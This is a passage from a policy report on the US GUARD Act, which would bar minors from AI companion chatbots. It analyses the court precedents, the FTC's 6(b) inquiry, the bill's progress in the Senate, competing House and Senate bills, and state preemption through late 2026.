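ITIF predicts that the bill would fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and isn't content-neutral, but ITIF doesn't discuss the relevant cases in detail. The most helpful precedent for opponents is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are protected speech and that the state needed a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. California relied on studies linking violent games with aggression, but the Court said they didn't prove that the games caused it and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

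The studies of companions and loneliness have the same weakness. The GUARD Act is also stricter in one respect than California's law, which still let a parent buy the game for a child. The bill's findings declare that protecting children from these products is a compelling governmental interest, but judges would decide whether it is.

Supporters have a better precedent in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. It applied a more lenient test because minors have no right to see such material and the burden on adults was only incidental. The ruling should help defend age checks for sexual chatbots, but it helps much less with companions that never mention sex, because the Court's reasoning depended on the kind of material Texas was restricting.

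Both precedents apply only if there is speech to protect, and Garcia's own case put that in doubt. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. She let product-liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. But she also allowed the company to raise its users' First Amendment rights, which may include a right to receive words that no human wrote. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

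A government lawyer would describe the GUARD Act as regulating a product that simulates a relationship. That description is harder to defend because the bill identifies the product partly by its output, such as words suggesting affection. Under current precedents, the ban on non-sexual companions looks like the most vulnerable part of the bill, and the requirement to disclose that a chatbot is an AI looks much safer.

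### Parental controls and a duty of care

Parental controls would intrude much less on privacy and leave families a choice. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) proposes that Congress require operating systems to offer a "child flag". A parent would set it once on a device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child, so adults wouldn't have to prove their age.

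A flag protects only children whose parents set it, and only on the devices where they set it. Controls can also be easy to evade. In the ChatGPT for Teens test, teenagers could get around their parents' study hours by deleting a word from the message box, avoid a scheduled shutdown by changing the device's time zone, and unlink their parents' accounts at any time. Better engineering could fix all three problems, but absent or overwhelmed parents might still not turn the controls on.

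A duty of care would instead legally require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It would suit Adam Raine's case better than the ban does, because it would apply whether or not ChatGPT was a companion. A court could ask whether OpenAI should have noticed that he kept returning to the subject of suicide, and what a reasonable company would have done. Teenagers could keep using products whose makers took such precautions.

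A duty of reasonable care is vaguer than an age limit, and a cautious company might respond by excluding minors anyway. If families enforced the duty through lawsuits, many cases would come only after a child had been hurt, and a bankrupt company might not pay. Mandatory testing before launch, which both Prinstein and Torney recommended, would partly address that delay. Congress could also combine an age limit for apps that sell simulated relationships with a duty of care for general assistants, where the GUARD Act's definition works worst.

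## How far have the FTC inquiry and the bills in Congress got?

The GUARD Act reached the Senate's calendar in May 2026, but by early December the full Senate had apparently not voted on it. The House has passed a weaker package that key senators reject. Any bill that hasn't become law by early January 2027 will lapse. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began a study of companion chatbots in September 2025, but a study can't restrict what companies offer.

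### The FTC inquiry

On September 11, 2025, five days before Garcia testified, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, which owns Google; Character Technologies; Meta and its subsidiary Instagram; OpenAI; Snap, which makes Snapchat; and X.AI, which makes Grok. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders.

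The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If the answers made it suspect a violation, it would have to pursue that separately. According to the FTC, the companies must explain, among other things:

- how they make money from users' engagement;
- how they develop and approve characters;
- how they test for harm before release and monitor it afterwards;
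- what they tell users and parents about risks, the intended audience and data collection;
- how they enforce their own rules, including age limits;
- how they use or share personal information from conversations.

The companies' answers to the FTC about engagement and characters could help show whether Garcia's most serious charge is true, that companies set out to make children emotionally dependent. A company's own account of how it designs characters and profits from long conversations would be much better evidence than the founders' public remarks.

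The inquiry also comes close to meeting another of Garcia's requests, that companies be forced to publish their research. But the companies give their answers to the FTC, not to parents. The agency may publish what it learns, except for trade secrets, but the law doesn't require it to publish anything. Its announcement gave no date for a report.

These studies can be slow. The FTC sent orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. Companies often negotiate over what they have to hand over, and staff then have to remove confidential material and compare answers from firms that keep their records differently. But a narrower study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took only about a year. Chatbots change quickly, so a report that took four years would describe products that few teenagers still used.

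On September 30, 2026, CNBC reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. That investigation is separate from the FTC's 6(b) study of companion chatbots, in which Anthropic did not receive an order. The report doesn't show that the study has led to an enforcement case.

### The GUARD Act's path through the Senate

Senator Hawley introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, with Senators Blumenthal, Britt, Murphy and Warner as cosponsors. Seven more had joined by December 10, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), a release from Hawley's office. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026, by 22–0, according to Townhall. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, reported the amended text on May 11, which put it on the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for the floor.

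By then the bill had 19 cosponsors, according to the official record of the reported bill. Thirteen are Democrats, including Dick Durbin and Sheldon Whitehouse, and six are Republicans, including Mike Lee and Tom Cotton. About a third of the Senate has backed the bill, counting the committee members who voted for it without sponsoring it.

A bill on the Senate calendar may never get a vote. On May 4, PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) reported that the Senate had not yet scheduled a vote on the GUARD Act, and there is no sign that it has held one since.

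The quickest way to pass the GUARD Act would be by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Shortly before the autumn recess, Blumenthal tried this with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill on social media, but Senator Rand Paul objected, as Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports. Without unanimous consent, the majority leader would have to give the GUARD Act several days of floor time, and supporters would usually need 60 votes to end debate. They might well have the votes, since nobody on the committee opposed the bill, but floor time is harder to get.

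In September 2026, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal, who sponsored the GUARD Act, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on "their AI bill". This was S. 2938, not the GUARD Act, and it would set up federal testing of advanced AI systems. Blumenthal was seeking floor action on two other bills that month or soon afterwards, while the GUARD Act stayed on the calendar.

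Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill can go to the President. The House version, led by Representatives Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, still has the older, broader age checks. The simplest course would be for the House to take up the Senate's bill. If the President vetoed it, both chambers would need two-thirds majorities to override him.

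Passing the Senate doesn't mean a bill will become law. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let people sue over AI-generated sexual images of them made without their consent. Ten months later, the House still hadn't taken it up. The Senate also passed a version of KOSA by 91–3 in 2024, but it never became law.

### The last weeks of this Congress

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then dies, and the sponsors have to reintroduce it and send it back through committee. Hagen (2026) wrote on November 25, in *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck*, that members had three weeks for a long list of business, with government funding at the top.

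With so little time, a small bill's best chance is usually to be added to a large one that Congress has to pass. The obvious candidate is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on November 17 that a package of amendments to the Senate's version included a bill by Hawley and Durbin on child sexual exploitation. Their bill would make it easier for victims to sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated abuse. Mollenkamp doesn't mention the GUARD Act among the measures under consideration. Lawmakers could still add it, but it doesn't look like a leading candidate.

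Another bill from that week, which Hawley and Durbin introduced on November 16, is closer to Garcia's concerns. It would ban the enforcement of arbitration agreements signed before any dispute arises, in cases where a minor was harmed online. In her written answers, Garcia had asked for a ban on forced arbitration. At a hearing the next day on the gaming platform Roblox, the law professor Myriam Gilles told senators that victims gain little from being allowed to sue if their cases then go to private arbitration, according to Mollenkamp. Because it was introduced so late in the year, the bill has very little chance of passing by itself before January, but it shows that Hawley's subcommittee has taken up more of Garcia's programme than just the age limit.

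A broader deal on children's safety also seemed some way off. In October, Representative Erin Houchin told reporters that staff from the House Energy and Commerce Committee had met their Senate counterparts on several issues. She guessed that children's online safety was "probably one of them", but didn't know of any negotiations during the recess on the social media age limit she wants in the package.

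Houchin has also cosponsored a bill that would make app stores send apps a signal of each user's age. It cleared a House subcommittee in December 2025, but the full committee's leaders left it out of their later package. The bill could make age checks under the GUARD Act cheaper, because the Act accepts some age information from app stores.

### The competing bills

The rival bill that has advanced furthest is the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which the House passed 267–117 on June 29, 2026. House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the bill received 11 more votes than it needed. It combines 12 earlier bills, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), and would require parental controls for AI chatbots as well as for games and messaging.

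One of those earlier bills, the SAFE BOTs Act, would make providers tell users clearly that a chatbot is an AI system and advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting, as Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) described it in March. Chatbots could not pose as licensed professionals such as doctors or therapists. The law firm Pillsbury says the package that passed contains portions of that bill, and *KIDS Act*, from Representative Cloud's office, confirms that chatbots would have to make disclosures to minors.

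These rules overlap with the GUARD Act's notices, but they wouldn't bar minors from companion chatbots. A 14-year-old could talk to a romantic character for three hours before getting a suggestion to take a break. The reminder addresses the very long conversations Garcia complained of, but it would do little for a child who doesn't want to stop.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced four bills on August 5, 2026. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes them as aimed at addictive design and AI chatbots. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) says the bills would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to adopt privacy safeguards for children and create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's access to chatbots. The Judiciary Committee had already approved the GUARD Act, also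 unanimously.

KOSA was among them, and it is the main obstacle to an agreement with the House. The Senate's text would put a duty of care on social media platforms, whereas the House package would require only "reasonable policies" against certain harms. Members of both chambers call the issue a red line. Senator Maria Cantwell dismissed the House package as "bad legislation with a good title", according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The dispute is about social media, but it has held up the chatbot rules in the same packages.

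Two other bipartisan Senate bills deal directly with chatbots. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855, on June 23. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework that would make chatbot providers prioritize child safety, privacy and parents' control. Curtis said parents deserved confidence that AI tools weren't "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence". Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill on companion chatbots on July 30. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that it would require safeguards for parents and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children.

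Unlike the GUARD Act, which would bar children from using AI companions, the Kim–Husted bill would regulate how companions behave with children. It also relies more on parents. Garcia has little faith in parental controls, but in her written answers she would let parents consent to some uses, so she might accept parts of this approach.

The sponsors of these bills don't necessarily oppose the GUARD Act. Schiff sits on the Judiciary Committee, which approved it with no votes against. But having several popular bills on one subject can make it harder for the strictest to pass, because leaders who dislike it can offer a vote on a milder one instead.

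### Preemption and the states

The GUARD Act would let states keep laws that protect chatbot users at least as well as it does. The KIDS Act would also allow stricter state laws, after a compromise in June between Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat. Pallone called it "a floor, not the ceiling". But a bipartisan coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that the package could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Pallone's statement of intent might help a state in court, but judges would start from the law's text.

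Public descriptions of the August bills, the SAFE KIDS Act and the Kim–Husted bill focus on safeguards and do not make clear how the legislation would affect state law. Ripon Advance calls the SAFE KIDS Act a "comprehensive federal framework", which could mean a minimum standard or a replacement for state rules. Many Senate Republicans and technology companies want federal law to override state AI laws, and PYMNTS expected Senate negotiators to revisit the question in any final package.

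Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported in June that the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing KOSA, federal age verification and a bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, says House negotiators expected the White House to support their package, "possibly in exchange" for later support of preemption of state laws.

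Other drafts would have gone about it more directly:

- A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, attributes the story to Reuters.

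President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a national AI law that would override state ones, but said the proposal should leave state child-safety laws alone. The effect on state rules for companion chatbots would depend almost entirely on such exceptions. A child-safety exception could protect a law about minors and companions, but it might not protect a general duty to respond to suicidal users of any age, and companies would have good reason to argue that it didn't.

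Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Unlike the proposed GUARD Act, the law lets people sue if a violation injures them. New York has required companion chatbots to have crisis procedures since November 2025, and its legislature has considered a further bill on minors, S 9051.

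State laws create pressure both for and against a federal law. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance. A company facing 20 different definitions of an AI companion has a reason to want one federal rule, even a fairly strict one. But parents in California already have some protection, and a weaker federal law that overrode the state's could leave them worse off.

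While Congress considers its bills, technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products, McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. Companies can have honest reasons to help draft a law, since a badly worded definition might cover a shop's customer-service bot. But a law that exempts general assistants would not cover products like the one Adam Raine used, and a company that wins exemptions in enough states can then ask Congress to adopt the same wording.

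### The Speaker, the President and the next Congress

House Speaker Mike Johnson has favoured limits on state AI laws, and in 2025 he defended a ten-year moratorium on them that the House had passed and the Senate then removed by 99–1. In September 2026, some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterm elections as "essentially shut" by then. Despite his reluctance to regulate AI in general, Johnson had let the KIDS Act, a children's safety bill, reach the floor for a vote in June.

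Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to AI regulation. Three months earlier, however, his administration had offered to support online-safety laws in exchange for preempting state laws. The GUARD Act fits poorly with that bargain because it leaves stricter state laws in place, but he might sign it anyway, given how many Republicans support it.

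Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that new AI legislation would still have to survive a presidential veto, and hopes this will produce lighter rules.

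If the GUARD Act lapses, its sponsors could reintroduce the amended text in January. The Judiciary Committee might approve it quickly, since its earlier vote was unanimous. Durbin, a cosponsor, is retiring. Under a Democratic majority, Hawley would also no longer chair the subcommittee that heard Garcia testify, but most of the bill's backers, including Blumenthal, would be in the majority.
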